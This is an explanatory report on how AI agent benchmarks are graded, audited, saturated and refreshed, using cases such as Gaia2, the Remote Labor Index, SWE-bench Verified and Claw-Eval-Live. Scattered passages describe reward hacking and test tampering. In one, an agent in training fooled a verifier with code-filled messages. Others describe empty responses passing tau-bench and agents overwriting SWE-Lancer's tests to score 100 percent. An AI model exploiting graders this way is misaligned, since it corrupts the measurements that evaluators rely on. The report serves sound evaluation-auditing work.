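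Scale AI reports 94.4 percent agreement among reviewers for the Remote Labor Index, far higher than for GDPval, but much of that agreement could come from how rarely agents succeeded. The best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects, so a reviewer who failed every project without looking at it would have matched the majority more than 97 percent of the time. The overall agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether reviewers agree about the few projects that pass.

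Two other figures avoid this problem. Precision is the share of accepted work that is actually right, and recall is the share of right work that the grader accepts. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, labelled 450 agent runs by hand and compared the labels with two automated graders. One was a language model that received all the agent's actions and the success criteria at once. The other, their verifier, combined programmed checks with a model:

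| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2's verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Almost half the runs that the model judge accepted were failures. The judge passed about 48 percent of the runs, while the figures imply that about 31 percent succeeded. Even with an agreement of 0.72, the judge could make a weak agent look average.

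The verifier does better because it leaves little for the model to decide. Each task comes with a reference solution that lists only the actions that change something, such as sending an email, so agents can read and search any number of times without affecting the result. The verifier first checks that the agent used the same tools as the reference solution, the same number of times. It then pairs each reference action with one of the agent's, requiring an exact match on details such as which email was involved and using the model only to compare free text. Finally, it checks the order and, where relevant, the timing. When Froger and colleagues replaced the verifier's model with either of two others, agreement fell only to 0.96, which suggests that limiting what the model judges matters more than which model is used.

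With grading this precise, an agent fails if, for example, it sends the right message through a different app from the one in the reference solution, so the task has to specify such choices in advance. Models can also learn to exploit a careful grader. In an early training experiment that used the verifier's verdicts as rewards, an agent learned to fill its final message with complicated strings of code that contained no answer. The model inside the verifier accepted these messages until the researchers added a separate check on style.

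### An automated judge that overrated newer models

Human labels from last year's models may not show how a judge will perform on this year's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test of this on the Remote Labor Index. Its researchers gave a frontier model the tools to open the agent's work and the professional's in real applications, inspect both and decide whether a client would accept the agent's. They set a single threshold so that the judge's overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent. Then they applied the judge to two newer models:

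| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's acceptance rates on the benchmark's 240 projects work out to 15 projects accepted by people and 43 by the judge. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15 that people accepted, it wrongly accepted the other 28, nearly two-thirds of the work it passed.

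The judge was much better at ranking the models. The rank correlation between its results and the human ones was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is encouraging, but it comes from very few models. A developer could use such a judge to check whether a new version is better than the last, but an employer using it to estimate how many projects an agent can finish would get a number two to three times too high.

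The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the difficulty of grading. To judge a 3D model or an animation, a grader has to open the project in professional software, use that software competently and look in the right places. Current agents are weak at this, whether doing the work or grading it. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, so a grader that looks only at the picture will accept the work.

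This also suggests why the calibration failed. A threshold can correct for a judge's average leniency on a particular set of work. If older models' failures were obvious at a glance, the threshold was never tested on failures that looked good, which newer models produce more often. The coffee wholesaler could have the same problem if its judge reads the finished report but never opens the workbook. As agents get better at producing tidy charts, that judge would miss a larger share of their wrong totals.

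### One success in several tries, or success every time

Two standard measures summarise the variation between an agent's attempts in opposite ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass to the power k") is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent has a 0.7 chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 0.973, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.343. The same agent can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable depending on which metric is used.

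An employer who relies on every result of recurring work, as the coffee wholesaler does, needs pass^k. Pass@k is useful when someone can easily recognise a successful attempt. For example, a programmer with a thorough set of tests may need only one version of the code to pass.

Pass@k becomes misleading when the check is unreliable. If an agent keeps trying until a judge accepts its work, more attempts increase the chance of acceptance without making the accepted work any better. If the judge's precision is 0.53, as it was for the model judge on Gaia2, about half of the accepted work will be wrong.

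Designers should estimate both measures task by task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and zero if b is larger than a. With three successes in five attempts, pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3. The designer then averages over tasks. An overall success rate of 70 percent isn't enough to calculate either measure, because it could come from an agent that has a 70 percent chance on every task or from one that always succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. For the second agent, pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0.7, and an employer could simply keep it away from the tasks it can't do.

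Both formulas also assume that the attempts don't influence each other. In Yi and colleagues' k = 2 results, the agent reads an expert's comments before making its second attempt, so these results are not comparable with an ordinary pass@2.

### Graders that accept wrong work or reject right work

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers find faults in tests. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive grade indicates success. The reporting section includes whether the designers disclose known flaws and give the statistical uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had problems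 with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity and all ten fell short on reporting.

Some grading faults let an agent pass without doing the task. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38 percent of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should have recognised this and refused, but the grader checked only that the database had not changed. An agent that always returned an empty response passed all of these tasks and outscored one based on GPT-4o. Other τ-bench tasks required particular text somewhere in the answer, and an agent could meet that requirement by printing the entire database.

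In other benchmarks, the agent could tamper with the tests used to grade it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but agents could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. An agent could score 100 percent without doing any work by replacing the tests with one that always passes. A less serious and probably more common fault is a test that covers too little. KernelBench tested programs for graphics chips with random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

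Graders also reject correct work. In the part of OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed since its release, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 10.7 percent of the runs, the agent had done the job but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7 percent the task was impossible or broken. One OSWorld task, for example, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

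Error rates varied by benchmark. WebArena's graders had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, while Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, whose programs check specific records and fields in business software. If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and the average error rates apply to the other 60, about six of those failures would really be successes and three would be broken tasks. The agent would then have completed about 46 of 97 usable tasks, or 47 percent. This assumes that all 40 passes were genuine, which Dong and colleagues couldn't establish because they examined only failures.

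Designers easily mistake a grader's fault for an agent's. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tests for agents that rebuild old software. The researchers found 28 defects in their own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work and 2 of which accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. The number of false passes may be small partly because people check the grader after a surprising failure but rarely after a pass.

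### Auditing a grader

An audit can start before any agent takes the test. The designer submits work whose correct grade is already known, including an empty response, a response that lists every possible answer, and correct solutions in both usual and unusual forms. For the March report, a version with the regions in a different order should pass and one with a region missing should fail. Froger and colleagues tested Gaia2's verifier by altering reference solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict. Such tests catch only the errors that somebody thought of, so the team added the 450 hand-labelled runs.

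Trial runs can reveal other faults. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. In mock runs, agents passed one type of attack with suspicious consistency because they could contact the target server directly instead of forcing the application to do so. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percent. A second check looked for a "sleep" command in the database log without confirming that the command had run, which overstated performance by 32.5 percent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating the answer key when several independently written solutions match each other but not the key, though the models may share an error.

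Language models can do some of the searching for grader defects. In *Veritas* (2026), one agent reads a grader's source code and writes work designed to get the wrong verdict, and a second agent tries to refute each finding. The researchers count a defect only after running the example through the real grader. In one biology task, they found that an agent could list any number of genes that didn't belong without being penalised. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that examines a benchmark's files and, where available, the records of agents' attempts. The tool's confidence ratings are the model's own estimates, and an expert still has to decide which findings are real.

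The designer should then have people review a random sample of both passes and failures. Dong and colleagues' procedure is worth copying. They sorted failures into four groups: genuine failures, successes the grader had missed, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. Models from two companies labelled all 150 runs separately. Two groups of people, who could not see the models' labels, then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. This concentrates human effort on the hard cases while checking whether the models make the same mistakes.

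If the audit measures a, the share of right work the grader accepts, and b, the share of wrong work it accepts, the designer can correct the reported pass rate q. The true success rate is

s = (q − b) / (a − b).

If a grader accepts 95 percent of correct work and 20 percent of wrong work, a reported pass rate of 60 percent implies a true rate of about 53 percent. The designer should publish both acceptance rates beside the score, along with the faults that remain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) includes this kind of disclosure. It goes through the parts of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. The correction holds only while the two acceptance rates stay the same. The Remote Labor Index's judge accepted far more wrong work from newer models than from the older ones used to calibrate it, so each new generation of agents needs a fresh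 sample of human grades.

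## Using a fixed set of tasks, and seeing when it wears out

Once designers trust the graders, they have to decide whether to give every later agent the same tasks. A fixed suite does some things better than any alternative, although Yi and colleagues use "static" as a criticism. Several of the faults people blame on fixed suites have other causes.

### What a fixed suite does well

If two agents attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare them task by task. Suppose agent A passes 350 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 330. Both pass 305, A alone passes another 45 and B alone passes another 25. If only A passes b of the n tasks and only B passes c of them, the difference in scores and its standard error are

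D = (b − c) / n  and  SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

A leads by 4 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. If each agent had faced its own random set of 500 tasks, the standard error would have been about 2.9 points, and A's lead could easily have come from drawing the easier set.

Other people can also repeat a test that uses fixed tasks. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes how the maintainers of SWE-bench ran the current generation of models with the same agent. This gave readers scores that didn't come from the companies selling the models.

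A fixed suite can also show when a product gets worse. Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new filter for cybersecurity requests, which also caught some harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model scored 54.8 percent on APEX-SWE, one of Mercor's own benchmarks, down roughly 10 points from June. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly moved, which suggests that the filter caused the drop rather than a general decline. If Mercor had used new coding tasks the second time, it could not have ruled out that they were harder.

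### Four faults and how to check for them

| Fault | Effect on scores | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Hides differences between strong agents | Scores bunch near the top | Run the same agents on harder tasks |
| Leakage into training data | Raises them | Agents do better on tasks they could have seen | Compare old tasks with new ones, or public with private |
| Faulty tests | Usually lowers and caps them | Scores stall, and strong agents fail the same tasks | Have experts audit those tasks |
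| Optimising for the suite | Raises them more than it raises ability | Gains don't appear elsewhere | Measure the same gain on new tasks |

*Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, gives a clear example of saturation. Six leading models scored between 88 and 93 percent on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, but between 20 and 58 percent on version 4. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on the older version (92.8 to 89.9) but far lower on the newer one (27.3 to 57.9). Both models' scores on the older version were too close to the maximum to show a gap of that size.

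Leakage means that a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. One check compares an agent's score on tasks published before its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, with its score on later tasks. The later tasks may be harder, though, so it helps to run an older model that could have seen neither set. An estimate of the effect is then

(P − Q) − (P₀ − Q₀),

where P and Q are the newer model's scores on exposed and unexposed tasks, and P₀ and Q₀ are the older model's. If the newer model scores 80 and 65 and the older one 50 and 45, the estimate is 10 points. The same formula works for public and private tasks. It is only rough, because a difference in difficulty may not affect a weak model and a strong one equally.

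*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by disguising the same tasks. Its software rewords the bug report, renames a project's files and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), and reorders and rewrites parts of the code, while keeping the bug and the rest of the program's behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks created after the models' release, agents took more steps with the disguise but succeeded about as often as without it, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks much harder.

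Some of what the models lost may have been ordinary familiarity with popular software, which a human programmer would have too. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models could recall file paths up to 76 percent of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53 percent of the time outside it. The results of Chen and colleagues' memory test are harder to explain this way. Each model supplied task-specific details missing from its prompt for more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recalled part of the fix or its tests for more than 18 percent.

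Leakage may matter most on hard tasks, which separate the best agents. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports how the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified scored after researchers removed tasks they judged contaminated. Overall scores fell by up to 11.8 percent of their original value, but scores on tasks rated at one to four hours of human work fell by more than 20 percent.

Developers sometimes remove suspect tasks themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This is sensible, but two developers who exclude different tasks are not reporting results on the same suite. Publishing the score on the full set as well would help.

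Faulty tests limit the score an agent can reach. If the tests for a share f of the tasks reject every reasonable solution, an agent with no inside knowledge can't score above 1 − f. Agents may then appear to have stopped improving when they have only run out of tasks they can pass.

A developer can also fit an agent to a suite without seeing any answers, for instance by training on similar tasks or adjusting the scaffold until the score rises. Cognition's benchmark, FrontierCode, allows a check for this. Cognition trained SWE-2 from another company's model, Kimi K3, and reported that the score on FrontierCode 1.1 rose from 44.2 to 50.0 percent. The next month, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 17.7 percent and SWE-2 scored 23.9 percent on a harder set of tasks. SWE-2's lead was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit of the extra training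 doesn't seem limited to the old tasks. Since Cognition built both versions, an outsider's tasks would be a stronger test.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts from a GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or a request for a feature, that programmers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. After it changes the code, hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The agent must pass every test to complete the task. The benchmark is called "Verified" because three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

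OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138.

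OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so that percentage is a poor estimate for the whole suite. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500. Even with the other tasks unaudited, that is well above the earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

The most common fault was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. Other tests checked for things nobody had requested. One task describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. For the coffee wholesaler, this would be like rejecting the March report for lacking a forecast that the brief never mentioned.

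OpenAI also found leakage. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could only have remembered. Given just a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted verbatim a comment from the original code, and GPT-5.2 recalled an exact fix. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

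Leakage and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the issue does not state, an agent working only from the issue has little chance of guessing it, while one that remembers the original fix can use the right name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not mention, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark rather than programming ability, and stopped reporting the score.

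Scores have kept rising since. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (van Weelie, 2026) reports 95.0 percent for Fable 5 in June. If that covers all 500 tasks, the agent passed 475, including at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, since only 418 tasks are outside that group. A more capable agent might infer some of the missing requirements from a project's conventions, and it might have memorized others. The score doesn't show how much each contributed.

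In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of leakage, but it later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict and others have tests that are too lenient, so the faults can push scores in either direction. OpenAI attributes the problems in both benchmarks to their source material. Programmers wrote the issues, fixes and tests while collaborating, often over long discussions, and these don't always form a self-contained task.

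### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code that passes sound tests may still not be code that a project would use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this difference. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR, which evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

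The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The average test score was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' average score, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug.

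METR does not present this as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The study also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but that result largely disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

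FrontierCode's grading is meant to reflect the maintainers' judgment. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the code. A task's score is the weighted share of criteria the code meets, but failing any blocker reduces it to zero, as breaking a safety rule does in Harness-Bench.

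Several checks address faults in the older suites. A language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so a correct fix shouldn't fail over a name like `get_annotation`. The agent must also write its own tests, which have to fail on the original code to show that they can detect the problem. Another check limits which files the agent may alter. Before the team accepts a task, its author tries to pass with deliberately bad code, then writes a valid solution unlike the expected one, to see whether the grader rejects the first and accepts the second.

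Version 2.0 has 43 percent more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both. This resembles the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, since both involve requirements that the request doesn't state. The difference is whether a competent colleague would have inferred the requirement from the request and the code. Deciding that takes someone who knows the project, which is a good reason to have maintainers write the criteria.

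Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5 percent, compared with 54.6 percent on version 1.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 49.1 percent for that newer model. These scores aren't acceptance rates, because code that passes every blocker can still lose marks for style. The share that passes all the blockers is therefore at least as high as the score. The criteria also only predict what a maintainer would decide. A blind review of finished code, like METR's, would be a good test of those predictions.

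### Why the Remote Labor Index stayed informative

The Remote Labor Index is also a fixed suite, yet its scores still separated the leading models a year after its release. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 categories of work. They ruled out physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking) and work that reviewers couldn't easily inspect on a web platform. That left 43 categories. They recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of past work, usually for far less than the original job had cost.

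The team collected 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 categories. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. Like UpBench, the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client.

| Date | Best model or agent | Projects completed | Known set-up |
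|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Limit of $30 per project |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Limit of $150 and 24 hours, desktop with over 30 professional programs, critic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High effort setting |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For the July figure, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that Fable 5's first score, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was finished. If it had failed every missing project, it would still have scored 14.6 percent.

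At first the index had the opposite problem to saturation, because scores were too low to distinguish one weak agent from another. A score of 2.5 percent is six projects out of 240. So Mazeika and colleagues also had reviewers compare two agents' work directly, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that reviewers will prefer the higher-rated agent's work. The ratings showed progress even while agents failed nearly every project.

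The team published only 10 projects and kept 230 private for scoring, which probably helped the index last. The 10 public projects appear to count towards the published rates too, since every rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, but they could add at most 4.2 percentage points. Human reviewers also decide every official result, which avoids the inflated scores that the automated judge gave newer models.

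The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is far too large to be luck, but it reflects both better models and better set-ups. In 2025, agents worked either from a command line or through a simulated desktop. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, they had both, along with professional software for design, video and audio, much more time, and a powerful graphics chip when needed. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. The Center found that this critic improved results.

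If S(M, H) is the score of model M in set-up H, the total improvement from an old model and set-up to new ones is

S(M₂, H₂) − S(M₁, H₁) = [S(M₂, H₂) − S(M₁, H₂)] + [S(M₁, H₂) − S(M₁, H₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of the better model and the second that of the better set-up. Separating them would require running a 2025 model in the 2026 set-up, and Scale AI's leaderboard lists no such run. The set-up's effect could be large. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly on the same tasks.

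Comparing models that were tested together is a better way to judge them. In July, Fable 5 scored nearly twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3 percent with the same kind of scaffold. Fable 5's spending limit was three times as high, but mainly because it cost more to run. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. A gap that wide suggests a much better model, though the conditions may not have been identical, since the table lists Fable 5.2 at high effort and the others at their highest available setting.

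The July results also showed that the success rate on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. This was surprising because agents tend to do worse on programming tasks that take people longer, and researchers often summarise an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete. Agents can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. The slight rise means little, because there were so few successes to divide among projects of different lengths. Still, the lack of a clear fall suggests that designers may not be able to delay saturation by choosing longer jobs.

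### Which faults come from keeping the tasks

A fixed set of tasks eventually saturates because agents improve and the tasks don't get harder. How soon this happens depends on how hard the tasks were at the start. Fixed tasks also make it easier to optimise for the suite, since developers have more time to adjust their agents to them.

Leakage depends more on whether the tasks are published. SWE-bench's issues and fixes were already online when researchers turned them into a benchmark, while most of the Remote Labor Index has stayed private. But keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them, as with Cognition's FrontierCode. SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public, so outsiders could examine them in detail. Private tasks can still leak, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to the company's servers.

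Keeping tasks fixed doesn't cause faulty tests. The test that demanded `get_annotation` was already wrong when OpenAI released it. Keeping the same tasks at least gives people time to find and repair such errors. Replacing them can help with saturation and leakage, but new tasks made in the same way can have the same faults, as SWE-bench Pro showed, so every new batch needs its own audit.

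## Replacing tasks over time while keeping scores comparable

Replacing a suite's tasks makes scores harder to compare, because agents tested before and after the change attempt different tasks. Maintainers therefore need a supply of new tasks and a way to tell whether they are harder than the old ones. New tasks can come from recent evidence of what work people want done, from experts who keep contributing, or from software that alters existing tasks.

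### Fresh evidence of demand

Yi and colleagues promise to refresh UpBench regularly, but they report results for a single set of 322 jobs, so we can't tell from them whether scores would stay comparable after a refresh. A marketplace is a good source of new tasks because clients keep posting jobs. UpBench also records when each contract began and ended, so its maintainers could build a release entirely from jobs newer than a model's training data.

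*Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is built from a changing list of the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a marketplace of add-ons for the AI assistant OpenClaw. The team plans to take a new copy of the list each quarter and build a new release from it. Once a release is out, its tasks, files and graders don't change, so other people can repeat the test.

To get from skills to tasks, the team groups the skills into patterns of work, such as coordinating several tools, and groups the patterns into families. If r_p is the popularity of pattern p, the weight of family f is

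w_f = (sum of r_p over the patterns in f) / (sum of r_p over all patterns).

Families with more weight get more draft tasks. The team turns the drafts into working tasks and screens them with pilot models. For the April 2026 release, 157 candidates passed and an optimisation program selected 105. In 87 of the selected tasks, the agent works with simulated business services such as email, calendars and finance systems. In the other 18, it repairs files and programs.

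The program excludes tasks that every pilot model passes or every pilot model fails, and it must include at least one task from each of 22 families. Among the selections that meet these rules, it searches for the one that best preserves a chosen ranking of the pilot models. This makes it less likely to include tasks on which a weaker model beats a stronger one, so the release will tend to reproduce the chosen ranking. The final mix also may not match the popularity weights, because the rules require only one task per family.

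Downloads are only a rough sign of demand, since somebody may download a skill and never use it. *RealClawBench* (2026) compares benchmarks, including Claw-Eval, with records of actual use. Claw-Eval is a fixed suite of 300 tasks, closely related to Claw-Eval-Live. About 54 percent of its task mix would have to change to match 76,155 real OpenClaw sessions, and about 62 percent to match 11,638 sessions from a later period. The sessions all come from users of one assistant, but the increase suggests that a fixed suite can match what people want less well over time, even if every task in it still works.

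The project page for *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) listed the April release as version 1.0 and version 1.1 as planned for the following quarter. Li and colleagues' published results cover only version 1.0, so they show how to build a release from current demand but not how to compare one release with the next.

### Rolling contributions from experts

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks from more than 250 experts, who upload finished projects that took them days or weeks. Each submission must include a description, the input files, the software, the expected result and a grading method. Reviewers accept it or send it back for revision, as they would a conference paper. Engineers then build and test the task, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer and whether the grading is too strict or too lenient.

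The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of digital work. The fields come mainly from the US government's classification of occupations. Of the tasks, 150 are public, 1,017 are private and 323 are waiting for a final check. The maintainers plan to replace public tasks with private ones from time to time.

The 1,490 tasks come from 960 workflows. One manufacturing workflow, for example, has 18 tasks that differ only in the workpiece and share a grader. An agent that can do one of these can probably do most of the others, so the collection provides less information than 1,490 unrelated tasks would.

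Moving tasks from the private pool to the public set could also change the scores. Sun and colleagues ran one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold, on the full collection. It did well in roughly the same fields as on the public tasks (a correlation of 0.89), but its pass rate was higher than on the public tasks alone, because all the hardest tasks are public and the private pool has a larger share of easy ones. If the maintainers chose replacements at random, the public set would become easier and agents would seem to improve. The hardest tasks are meant to leave room for future progress, but they are also the most exposed to leakage because they are all public.

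### Altering old tasks automatically

Experts are slow and expensive, and *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses agents to write harder tasks. Its system, TRACE, starts with a task from GAIA, an older suite of questions for general assistants. An agent called the proposer studies the task and suggests ways to make it harder. Another, the executor, explores these ideas by searching the web and running code, and records each action and its result. Once the executor has a working solution, it writes a question that the solution answers.

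A validator then checks that the recorded steps give the same results when repeated and that the reasoning is coherent. Finally, a separate model with the same tools tries the new task without seeing the solution. If that model succeeds reliably, the system rejects the task as too easy or sends it back for more work.

To answer one GAIA question, an agent must find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. TRACE turned this into a question about how many kilograms of fish a person could carry in identical open-topped cylinders made from 5 square metres of sheet metal, if no full cylinder may weigh more than 80 kilograms. The original question takes one lookup, while the new one also takes some geometry and calculus.

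Guo and colleagues tested four models on the original tasks and on two rounds of altered ones:

| Model | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

The tasks became harder, but they also showed smaller differences between these models. The gap between the best and worst models fell from 20 points on the original tasks to less than 6 in round 2. The round 2 percentages correspond to 69 tasks, so that gap is only four tasks. The share of tasks that mainly involve images and other media also fell from 17.1 to 4.8 percent in round 1, while the share that combine several abilities rose from 4.0 to 12.0 percent. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from testing different abilities.

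Repeating the steps shows that a solution is reproducible, but not that it is right. The same model plays the proposer, executor and validator, so it could misread a source when writing a task and again when checking it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people did not review all the tasks. The last filter can raise the share of tasks with wrong official answers, because a solver usually fails them, so these tasks tend to survive. In one round the filter cut 115 tasks to 73. If 10 of the 115 had wrong answers and all 10 survived, their share would have risen from 9 to 14 percent.

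An altered task is also no longer one that a client requested. TRACE might turn the March report that the coffee wholesaler's sales manager asked for into a harder problem about which discount would have maximised profit.

### Why a score can move

When a benchmark's tasks change, scores can change because agents improved, the tasks became easier or harder, or the mix of work changed. Claude Opus 4.6 led the April release of Claw-Eval-Live with 66.7 percent. It passed all 18 repair tasks but only 59.8 percent of the 87 business tasks. If the next release had 36 repair tasks and 69 business tasks of the same difficulty, the same model would score about 74 percent.

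Removing tasks that agents have mastered can also hide progress, as with the chart-making task that Epoch AI dropped from its own test. Claw-Eval-Live excludes tasks that every pilot model passes, so it will automatically drop mastered tasks if later releases use stronger pilot models.

### Linking releases with anchor tasks

Suppose agent A scored 60 percent on release 1 and a newer agent, B, scored 55 percent on release 2. The maintainers keep a set of anchor tasks from one release to the next, and on these A scored 50 percent and B scored 65 percent. B did better on the shared tasks, so its lower score on release 2 probably means that release is harder.

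The one-parameter item response model, which testing organisations use to compare people who sat different exams, turns this into an estimate. It gives the chance of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

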